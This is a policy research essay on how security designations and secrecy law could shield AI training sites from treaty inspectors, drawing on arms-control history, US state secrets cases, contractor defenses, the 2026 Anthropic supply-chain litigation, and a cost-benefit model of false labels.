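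Experts disagree about the Parchin evidence. *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* (Kelley 2015) questions whether the chamber ever existed. FDD (2017), from a think tank very critical of Iran, stresses that the particles survived years of cleaning and suggest undeclared uranium. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear records, and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published photographs from the archive that it said showed the chamber. Iran called the archive a fabrication. If the photographs are genuine, as seems likely, the military label was shielding evidence of weapons work.

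Iran also had real secrets. Parchin makes munitions, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, so the government had grounds to fear what inspectors might pass on. But that fear explains a general reluctance better than it explains why Iran refused access to one building for four years while extensively altering it.

### The biological weapons visits of the 1990s

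In 1989 a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and revealed a huge biological weapons program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The Soviet Union ran the program despite having joined the treaty that bans such weapons. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that the Soviet hosts deliberately used up the visitors' time with speeches and long meals. A Soviet team visited American sites, including military ones, that December.

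In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. The three governments would then work out rules for reciprocal visits to military laboratories, with protection for confidential information.

Western teams visited Russian civilian institutes in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited two plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, a government animal disease laboratory and a vaccine maker in Liverpool. The planned visits to military sites never took place because the governments could not agree on terms, and the talks stalled in the mid-1990s. The Russian military institutes at Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg therefore remained closed to Western teams, even though commercial companies had admitted Russian ones.

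The military sites mattered most. In 1979 anthrax leaked from the one at Yekaterinburg, then called Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and it was 1992 before President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility. Secrecy at that site had certainly hidden a violation. Much less is known about what the three institutes were doing by the mid-1990s, because no Western inspector has seen them. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

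A military laboratory can also have lawful secrets, since the treaty allows defensive research and an enemy would want to know which vaccines don't work. The United States had such secrets too. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, which American officials considered defensive. Russia would have disputed that, which may be one reason neither side pressed very hard for visits to military sites.

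### India's list

India settled in advance where inspectors could go, so it never had to turn them away. It has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005 the United States offered it civilian nuclear trade if it separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. The Indian government insisted on deciding alone which facilities were civilian.

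Under India's separation plan of 2006, which the IAEA later circulated as INFCIRC/731, the main test was whether inspections would harm national security. But the plan also excludes any facility "located in a larger hub of strategic significance", even if it does not normally do strategic work. A purely civilian reactor can therefore stay closed to inspectors because of what is near it. US rules for nuclear inspections also allow exclusions based on "proximity", but only where there is a risk that inspectors would gain access to the nearby defense site.

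India offered 14 of its 22 power reactors for inspection, counting those under construction, and excluded the other eight and its fast breeder reactors. The IAEA and the countries that export nuclear technology accepted this in 2008. Nobody outside India has inspected the excluded facilities under the arrangement, so there are no later findings to compare with India's claims.

India openly said that it was keeping part of its program for weapons, so most of this was not a pretext. Under the hub rule, India left two ordinary power reactors at Kalpakkam off the civilian list because the complex also holds a prototype reactor for nuclear submarines, which any government would protect. This protected the submarine work but also left India free to use the power reactors' plutonium for weapons.

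India found a narrower way to keep inspectors out of its main research center in Mumbai, which does weapons work. The center had a small research reactor with a fuel core that France had supplied. India offered to move the core elsewhere and let the IAEA safeguard it there, so the fuel would not be exempt. A government could do much the same with AI by moving commercial training off a sensitive campus.

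### Do the cases follow a pattern?

The cases have less in common than the word "label" suggests:

| Case | When the label came | What it closed | Time gained | Special procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, sensitive sites | Often as inspectors arrived | Military and security buildings | Under an hour in the best-documented case | Small entry teams, 1996 |
| Iraq, presidential sites | With inspectors on the road | Eight sites, about 1,000 buildings | About six months | Diplomats accompany inspectors, 1998 |
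| Iran, Parchin | Long before the request | One location in a military complex | About four years | Iran takes the samples, 2015 |
| Russia, military laboratories | Long before the request | Whole institutes | No end date | None agreed |
| India | In a published plan | Whole "hubs" | No end date | India's own list, 2006 |

Only Iraq clearly applied labels after inspectors had chosen a site. This timing is the most suspicious, and an agreement could make late labeling harder by requiring states to register sensitive areas and their boundaries at the start. But early labels can be too broad, as in India and Russia, which applied theirs in advance and closed entire complexes.

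Delay was useful even when inspectors eventually got in. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a favorite Iraqi tactic was to hold inspectors up for an hour or two while staff "cleansed" a site, and Iraq risked little beyond more sanctions and limited air strikes. Physical traces survived the cleaning at Parchin, but a training run might leave none. Iraq gained six months at its palaces, and in that time the 98,000 commercial chips on the hypothetical campus could complete about six training runs of 10^26 operations each.

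Special procedures usually gave inspectors less than they had asked for. In Iraq they accepted small teams and then diplomatic escorts, although the Security Council had already given them unrestricted access. At Parchin they agreed not to be in the room when samples were taken. The procedures were still better than no access, since the palace visits produced agreed maps and the Parchin samples contained the uranium particles. Their main weakness was that the two sides wrote them during a dispute, while the inspected state controlled the site and had time to prepare it.

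### How far the comparison goes

Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and Iran and Russia were suspected of specific violations, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how the United States would treat inspectors under an AI agreement it had chosen to join. But Iraq had stronger reasons to give way. In November 1998 it reversed a ban on inspections under threat of an American air strike, and nobody could credibly make such a threat against the United States or China.

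These are also cases that went badly, so they make labels look more damaging than they usually are. Even in Iraq, inspectors made more than 870 site visits in the six months to October 1997, most of them without obstruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Those systems were developed only after weaker ones and some serious failures.

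The largest difference is that private companies played little part in these cases. Pfizer and the Liverpool vaccine maker received visitors, but no company is known to have sought a security label for its own buildings. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that private ownership should normally make inspections easier. They argue that an agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state learns how to defeat the other militarily. If catching cheating requires more openness than that limit allows, no agreement is possible. Civilian firms' sites with no security role have few military secrets to expose, so they can be opened further before reaching the limit. Most of frontier developers' training sites probably still fit that description, but each piece of classified work moved into them reduces how much they can safely reveal and makes an agreement harder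 to reach.

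## How do US courts treat secrecy claims that protect the government and its contractors?

If the US government labeled a commercial data center security-sensitive to keep inspectors out, a judge asked whether the label was honest might well never find out. US courts let the government withhold secret evidence with fairly little justification, even when that ends the case, and other rules protect companies that do what the government asks. In 2026, two courts did look closely at one security label, the "supply chain risk" label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic after a contract dispute, and reached opposite results.

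### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege is the government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set its modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, who then treated the government's negligence as proven and ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court, which did not read the report either, reversed the ruling by six votes to three.

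Under *Reynolds*, the state secrets privilege belongs to the government, and a private company can neither claim nor waive it. The head of the department that controls the information must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. The judge should probe harder when the other side badly needs the evidence, but no amount of need overcomes the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The judge shouldn't automatically insist on reading the document, even alone in chambers.

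The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded them. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers came across it in 2000. It showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires, and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. It contained no details of the secret equipment.

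The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. They lost in 2005 because the appeals court thought the original claim could be read as protecting information about the B-29 and its mission, as well as the equipment on board. That reading is possible, so the case doesn't prove that the Air Force lied. But the Supreme Court had accepted a secrecy claim over a document that would have greatly helped the widows and that contained much less secret information than the justices probably imagined.

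A successful secrecy claim always removes the secret evidence from the case. The plaintiff can sometimes continue with other evidence, but the court dismisses the case if the plaintiff can't prove it without the secret, if the defendant needs the secret for a valid defense, or if the whole subject of the suit is secret.

### When the privilege hurts or helps a contractor

The government decides whether to claim the privilege, so a contractor can't count on it. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas learned this after agreeing in 1988 to build a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for the Navy. The project ran late and over budget, and in 1991 the Navy canceled the contract, blamed the companies and demanded back $1.35 billion. The companies said the government had caused the delay by failing to share what it knew about stealth technology. They could not prove this without secret evidence, and the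 government claimed the privilege.

In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but could not collect the $1.2 billion a lower court had awarded them. The Court reasoned that companies that sign secret contracts accept the risk that a court may be unable to settle a dispute over those contracts.

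The state secrets privilege can also protect a contractor from a lawsuit if the government intervenes. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for allegedly planning the flights that took them to secret CIA interrogations. The government was not a defendant, but it joined the case and claimed the privilege. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the suit by six votes to five, although much of the information was already public.

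In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld the state secrets privilege even though the information at issue was publicly known. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantanamo Bay prisoner whom the CIA had tortured, wanted two psychologists who had worked as CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into a secret CIA prison in Poland. Journalists had written about the prison for years, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that it existed. The CIA's director argued that official confirmation would still damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. Seven of the nine justices agreed and treated confirmation by the contractors as equivalent to confirmation by the CIA.

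The same reasoning would matter for data centers. Their rough locations and the developers' military contracts are widely known, but the government could still refuse to confirm in court that a particular building is used for secret work.

A day after *Zubaydah*, the Supreme Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*. Muslims in southern California had accused the FBI of sending an informant into their mosques because of their religion. A 1978 surveillance law lets a judge examine certain secret records in private, and the Ninth Circuit had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the law does not mention the privilege and Congress would have to use clear language to limit it. They did not decide whether the lawsuit could continue. *Fazaga* suggests that if Congress wanted judges to examine security designations under an AI agreement, it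 should say so explicitly and specify what happens to the privilege.

Since 2009, Justice Department policy has barred the government from claiming the state secrets privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and has normally required the attorney general to approve each claim. The policy helps prevent careless claims, but outsiders can't sue to enforce it.

### The waste pits at Groom Lake

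The closest US case to that of a secret data center concerns an Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51. In 1994, former workers and the widows of two others sued, alleging that the base had burned toxic materials in open pits for years and that the smoke had made people ill. They wanted the Air Force to obey hazardous waste law and wanted to know what the workers had breathed in, but they did not ask for money.

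The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act applies to federal sites as well as private ones. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to inspect federal waste facilities every year and make the results public. The workers sued the Air Force and other defense officials for breaking the law, and separately sued the EPA for failing to enforce it.

The suit against the EPA led the agency to inspect the base and add it to its inventory of federal waste sites while the case was under way. The trial judge therefore considered the demands for an inspection and a listing moot, but thought the EPA had to publish the inspection results unless the president exempted the base.

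The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act lets a president exempt a federal facility from its requirements if this is "in the paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts at most a year, and the president must make a new decision to renew it. Each January, the president must report the year's exemptions and the reasons for them to Congress. In September 1995, President Clinton exempted the Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, but only from requirements to disclose classified information about the base to unauthorized people. The rules on handling waste still applied, and EPA inspectors could still enter.

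The suit against the Air Force failed because of the state secrets privilege. Sheila Widnall, the secretary of the Air Force, formally claimed the privilege over a long list of subjects, including environmental data. She argued that foreign intelligence services can work out what a base does from samples of its air, soil and water. Even a pile of ash could reveal a military secret if it contained chemical traces of a stealth coating. The judge read a classified statement from the government in private, agreed, and ended the case.

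On appeal, the workers argued that Congress had already provided a way to exempt a secret base from the waste law, through a presidential exemption that must be signed and renewed. They said the exemption's limits would mean little if the Air Force could use the privilege instead. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) because the two serve different purposes: the exemption frees a site from legal duties, while the privilege keeps evidence out of court. It also accepted that harmless-looking facts can reveal a secret when combined, so a court need not always separate them from sensitive ones. The court found that the whole subject of the suit was a state secret because the workers could not prove their claims without discussing what happened at the base. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case later that year.

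It is still unknown whether the Air Force broke the law at Groom Lake. The military tested stealth aircraft there, so the base did have real secrets, and the courts never found that the secrecy was a pretext. But the result would have been the same if the secrecy had been a pretext.

The yearly renewal requirement was a weak restraint, since Clinton and his successors renewed the exemption year after year. It did put a president's name on the decision and make the exemption public, which is more than section 307 of the chemical weapons act requires. A renewal rule might work better if someone outside the executive branch had to approve each renewal or if the president had to present new evidence each time.

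The courts treated inspecting the base and publishing the results as separate matters. EPA inspectors got inside because they worked for the same government and could hold clearances. Foreign inspectors under an AI agreement would be outsiders, so letting them see the site would itself be disclosure, and the government could use Widnall's argument against the visit itself. A foreign intelligence service could learn something about the work inside from electricity use and network traffic, as it could from soil samples.

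### What protects a company that follows orders?

A developer that turned inspectors away at the government's request might worry about lawsuits or penalties. US law gives government contractors several defenses, most of which depend on the government having authorized the company's actions.

The oldest contractor defense comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable, because the government had the power to order the work and the contractor had only carried it out. The defense fails if the contractor departs from its instructions. In 2016 the Court refused to protect a marketing company that had violated the Navy's explicit instructions by sending recruiting texts to people who had not agreed to receive them.

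The Supreme Court limited *Yearsley* further in February 2026, in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. Detainees at an immigration detention center that GEO runs in Colorado accused it of forcing some of them to clean the building and paying others a dollar a day for work. GEO argued that it was following government policy, and when a trial judge rejected that defense, it tried to appeal immediately. The justices ruled that the appeal had to wait until the case was over, because *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A developer that relied on *Yearsley* might therefore have to hand over documents and face questioning before any appeal, unless the government claimed the state secrets privilege over that information.

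In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The case concerned a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outward and the water pressure held it shut. *Boyle* could help a developer whose model failed in combat, if the Pentagon had specified the feature that failed, but it has little to do with who may enter a data center.

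Congress has gone further for companies that helped with surveillance. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration had telephone companies help the National Security Agency monitor communications without warrants. Customers filed more than 40 lawsuits, and in 2006 a judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss one against AT&T on state secrets grounds. In 2008 Congress passed a law requiring courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified any of several facts, such as that the president had authorized the program and the government had told the company in writing that it was lawful, or that the company had never given the alleged help.

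A judge can reject a certificate only if it lacks "substantial evidence". The attorney general can also have the judge review the evidence in private, and the judge's public ruling then can't reveal which of the grounds applied. The attorney general filed certificates that September, the San Francisco judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2011. The customers never learned from those cases whether the companies had helped. No such law exists for AI inspections, but Congress could write a similar provision for AI developers, under which an official's certificate that a site does secret work would end any lawsuit about the site.

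The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of private ones. Section 707 already protects anyone who obeys an order under the act from liability for "damages or penalties" that result directly or indirectly from doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Courts have interpreted this protection broadly. In 1976 an appeals court let McDonnell Douglas rely on it against an airline that had received its jets late, even though some of the government's demands for priority during the Vietnam War had been informal.

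If the Pentagon ordered a developer to give military training runs priority, section 707 of the Defense Production Act would probably protect the developer from claims by customers who had to wait. It is less clear whether "penalties" in that section would include fines under a future law on AI inspections. The act concerns production and supply, so an order that only told a developer to keep inspectors out may not fall under it. An order to keep a data center running without interruption might, and the company could then argue that an inspection would interrupt it.

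These defenses help a company that obeys the government. They would help less if the company had obtained a strategic designation by deceiving officials, because its conduct would exceed what those officials knowingly authorized. But an outsider would need evidence of the deception, and that evidence might be classified.

### One label, two courts

The Anthropic rulings are a better test of whether judges will question a security label, because most of the evidence was public. Hegseth had applied the supply chain label under two laws, which send challenges to different courts. Anthropic challenged the label under section 3252, a procurement law for the Pentagon's national security systems, before a trial judge in San Francisco. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court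 in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9, five days after it received formal notice of the label.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She reviewed the label itself under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, and found that it failed the Act's standard even though that standard defers to the agency. A judge may set a decision aside only if the challenger proves that it is arbitrary, breaks the law or ignores required procedures.

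Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. The government's main technical argument, made in a Pentagon memo, was that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to deployed models. The government's lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

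The Pentagon's procedure was also poor. The law requires the secretary to decide that no milder measure would work, and the record contained statements that none would but no discussion of any alternatives. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment in the record came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He completed it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the label. Under the Pentagon's nuclear rules, a request to exclude a site also starts with the official responsible for the contract there.

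Lin did not defer in the same way on the free speech claim. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that criticism. The government failed to do so, partly because Hegseth and President Trump had attacked the company's "arrogance" and politics while announcing the measures. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She concluded that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext for retaliation, and ordered relief that left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

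The D.C. Circuit had signaled a different approach in April, when it refused to suspend the other label while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao as the judges who issued that order, and the Clearinghouse's case file shows that the same three later decided the case.

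On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one. The 2018 act has its own standard of review, similar to the one Lin used. A court must set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or lacks substantial support in the record, among other grounds. The act also lets the government submit classified evidence that the company does not see. Applying that standard, Katsas wrote for the majority that judgments about national security call for "more deference", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

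The 2018 act covers anyone who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that "manipulate" can mean to control something skillfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow it, so neither word requires a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic could count as a risk because it controlled how its model behaved and declined to allow some uses. Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hostile actors who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a risk of any contractor willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

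The two rulings are partly compatible, because "subvert" suggests hostility more strongly than "manipulate" does, but they can't both be right about retaliation. Defense News reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim based on largely the same events that had persuaded Lin.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's earlier, temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

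The law is also unsettled on what a judge should do when an agency punishes a company in the name of security and the reason looks false. An article in the online journal Just Security, written before both rulings, pointed out that the Supreme Court had taken different approaches in two cases without reconciling them. In 2018 it upheld Trump's ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, deferring heavily to the stated security reason. A year later it blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason was contrived. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier, but agreed that the words "national security" should not end judicial review. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, so the two sides seem to agree on at least that point.

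### Would a court catch a false designation?

None of these doctrines bars treaty inspectors from a building. The privilege governs what evidence can be used in court, and the contractor defenses determine who pays for harm. Under an AI agreement, the executive branch would decide whether to admit inspectors, and judges would become involved only if somebody sued.

It is hard to see who would sue over a designation that kept inspectors out. Anthropic sued because the label was costing it business, but this kind of designation would suit the developer, or at least do it no obvious harm. A foreign government would struggle to enforce a treaty in an American court. Neighbors or workers could sue over pollution or injuries, as they did at Groom Lake, but those claims would not entitle them to have inspectors count chips.

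Even a willing plaintiff would have trouble proving pretext. Lin could see the signs of it because Hegseth and Trump had announced their motives on social media and the government had filed its entire record publicly. Officials who wanted to hide a training run would presumably be more discreet. They could classify the memo that justified the designation, and if the department's head formally claimed the privilege, the judge might never compare the memo with what was in the building. Roughly the same thing happened in *Reynolds*, where the families waited about half a century to see the report.

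Without learning any secrets, a judge might still notice careless mistakes, such as the wrong official having signed or a required finding being missing. Lin relied partly on defects of this kind. But they can occur only where a law sets procedures that officials must follow. Section 307 sets almost none for a president who refuses a chemical weapons inspection, so if Congress copied it for AI, a judge would have very little to check.

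## Would a company or a government gain by labeling commercial training as secret?

Judges would rarely get to examine a false security designation, so it matters who can make one and what it would cost them. A developer can't classify anything, but the government can, and it can also restrict a commercial model without classifying it. Real classified status would be expensive for a developer, which should discourage false claims. But a government could keep inspectors out of a building without imposing most of those costs on the company.

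### Who can apply the label?

US classification rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system. The order covers information, not buildings. Only an official with classification authority can classify information, and the information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do.

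The ownership rule excludes most commercial training. If a developer trains a model with its own money, chips and data, the Pentagon can't classify the training run just because it later buys access to the model. The Pentagon could classify models that a developer makes for it under contract, which might include OpenAI's "mission models".

Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, restrain competition or avoid embarrassment. Classifying a banned training run to hide it would therefore violate the order, provided that Congress had made the run illegal. Enforcement is weak, though. Officials must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to, but this rule creates no right that a court can review. People who lawfully hold the information can challenge its classification within the agency and then before an appeals panel. In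 August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO.

A developer can ask the government to classify its work, though it can't make that decision itself. If a contractor creates information that it thinks should be classified, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. If an agreement kept inspectors out during that time, a developer could delay an inspection by a month just by asking for a decision. The hypothetical campus would need about a month for a banned training run.

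A company can't apply for its own facility clearance either. According to *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles these clearances, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and DCSA checks that the company needs classified information for a classified contract. A developer that sold its models through a company like Palantir could find a sponsor without going to the Pentagon, but DCSA would still have to approve the request.

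Two older laws let the government impose secrecy on information it has never owned. Under one of them, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. The act mostly affects people who apply for patents, so the government would have little occasion to use it on a developer that treats its training methods as trade secrets.

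The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats most information about nuclear weapons design as "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, even someone with no connection to the government. If a model could explain how to build a nuclear bomb, its weights might arguably contain Restricted Data. The government could then limit who sees the weights, but inspectors could still count the chips.

No law makes AI training secret from birth in this way. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes a similar system that would classify the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, aims to stop Chinese espionage and does not discuss treaty inspections. If Congress adopted the idea, the developers' main training sites could hold state secrets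 even without a defense contract.

### What would secret status cost a developer?

If a developer obtained real classified status for a cluster where it trains commercial models, the people working there would need clearances. According to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The investigation took 97 of those days and the decision afterwards took 126. A Secret clearance took an average of 197 days.

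These waits look much longer than earlier ones partly because DCSA now averages all cases, whereas it used to report the fastest 90%. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which still uses the old method and covers more than contractors, gives 60 days for investigating the highest-risk cases in the same quarter. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that 86% of the older timeliness figures it analyzed were inaccurate, and that much of the data published for 2020–2024 understated the waits. The new average is probably more realistic, but DCSA's backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 that quarter, so a developer couldn't rely on that average.

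Waiting costs a company little if its staff can do other work in the meantime, but many of them couldn't if its main training project became classified. If 300 researchers who each cost $750,000 a year sat idle for 243 days, the developer would spend about $150 million on them. A sensible company would stagger the change to avoid this, but it would still lose time to competitors that hadn't classified anything.

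The company would also have to wait for a facility clearance. DCSA gives no estimate of how long one takes, according to the trade blog post *Getting a Facility Clearance*, and Anthropic's took 18 months. The company's senior manager and the officials in charge of site security and insider threats must hold clearances themselves (DCSA).

Some researchers could never work on training labeled secret, because the government reserves clearances for US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models. Two weeks later, it exempted those employees for one of the models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government presumably saw that Anthropic would struggle to work on the model without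 them, which suggests how much losing such researchers would hurt a developer.

Foreign investors are another obstacle. A company that foreign owners could control or influence can't get a facility clearance until it has dealt with that risk, for example by having approved US citizens exercise a foreign owner's votes. Small foreign shareholdings are usually manageable. A large one, such as the Japanese company SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, would at least raise questions.

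Classified training also requires a secure building and a network with no ordinary connection to the internet. Arnold argues that secure data centers take years to build, while AI models improve over months. Research on an isolated network would be slower because engineers couldn't freely download software or move results to the company's other clusters.

The largest cost might be lost sales. If the trained model were classified, the developer couldn't offer it to the public. A developer that wanted to avoid inspection would therefore want the building and the computation inside it classified, but not the resulting model. It would be awkward to explain why the training was a military secret when anyone could pay to use the model.

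Investors and foreign customers would also be wary. US securities rules let a company leave classified information out of its public filings, but investors would have to value a training program they couldn't examine. Foreign customers might worry about losing access to a model that the US government treated as a military asset. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analyst's article for the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the June restrictions will encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on models with public weights, including Chinese ones. But it also points out that a developer that works closely with the US government may find it easier to win contracts.

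### When would a false label pay?

A simple inequality shows how these costs affect a developer's decision. Seeking a strategic designation pays if

pV > C + qF

where V is the value of avoiding inspection, p is the chance that the label holds, C is the cost of secure status, q is the chance of exposure, and F is the penalty if the deception comes to light.

In a hypothetical case, avoiding inspection is worth $500 million to the developer and the secret label has an 80% chance of preventing inspection, so the expected benefit is $400 million. Secure status costs $150 million, and exposure carries a $1 billion penalty. The table shows the results for two probabilities of exposure, and how they change if the state pays for secure status.

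| Who pays for secure status | Chance of exposure | Expected benefit | Expected cost to developer | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | $400m | $350m | Gains $50m |
| Developer | 40% | $400m | $550m | Loses $150m |
| State | 20% | $400m | $200m | Gains $200m |
| State | 40% | $400m | $400m | Breaks even |

Falsely labeling commercial training as secret stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 25% if the developer pays, or 40% if the state pays.

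The US government already plans to bear some of these costs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff, better security at data centers, and technical support like that given to defense suppliers. The memorandum also calls for a plan that should include new high-security AI computing facilities, if Congress provides the money. These are reasonable ways to prevent theft, and nothing in the text concerns inspections, but they would also make secure status cheaper for a developer that wanted it to avoid inspection.

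The invented figures probably make deterrence look easier than it is, because $500 million is a small sum for a frontier developer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If a hidden training run added even 1% to that valuation, avoiding inspection would be worth over $9 billion, and a $1 billion penalty wouldn't deter the company even if exposure were certain.

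The penalty might also come late, because officials who can't set an earlier declassification date normally classify information for 10 years, and they can choose 25 instead. At an interest rate of 8%, a $1 billion penalty due in ten years is worth about $460 million today. In the invented case, where a 40% chance of exposure had made the false label unprofitable, this delay cuts the developer's expected cost from $550 million to about $335 million and makes the label profitable again.

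High costs also deter some frivolous claims but not the most dangerous ones. A developer that merely found inspections annoying wouldn't spend $150 million to avoid them, but one with a valuable banned training run to hide readily would.

A government faces a similar calculation, but much of what it could gain or lose has no obvious monetary value. Avoiding inspection might protect a military lead over China. The penalty would be mostly diplomatic, since other members could leave the agreement or close their own sites to inspectors in return. A US government that valued inspections in China would have a strong reason not to provoke this. Still, officials deciding on one site might care more about the immediate advantage than about setting a precedent that would harm their successors.

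The government and the developer can also have different interests. If the government wants to hide a training run, the developer may object to the expense and have to be paid or ordered to cooperate. If the developer wants the label, the officials who decide would lose very little by approving it. They might even prefer to approve it, because they would be blamed for a leaked secret but probably not for an unnecessary exclusion.

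### A label without the costs

The main weakness of cost as a deterrent is that a government may be able to exclude a site from inspection without classifying it. The Pentagon's nuclear exclusion and the president's power to refuse a chemical weapons inspection can both cover sites that do no classified work.

If an AI agreement had an exclusion like either of these, an official could put a data center on a list without having to change anything inside it. The same researchers, including foreign ones, could keep training the same models on the same network, and the developer could sell the results without needing new clearances. C in the inequality would therefore be close to zero.

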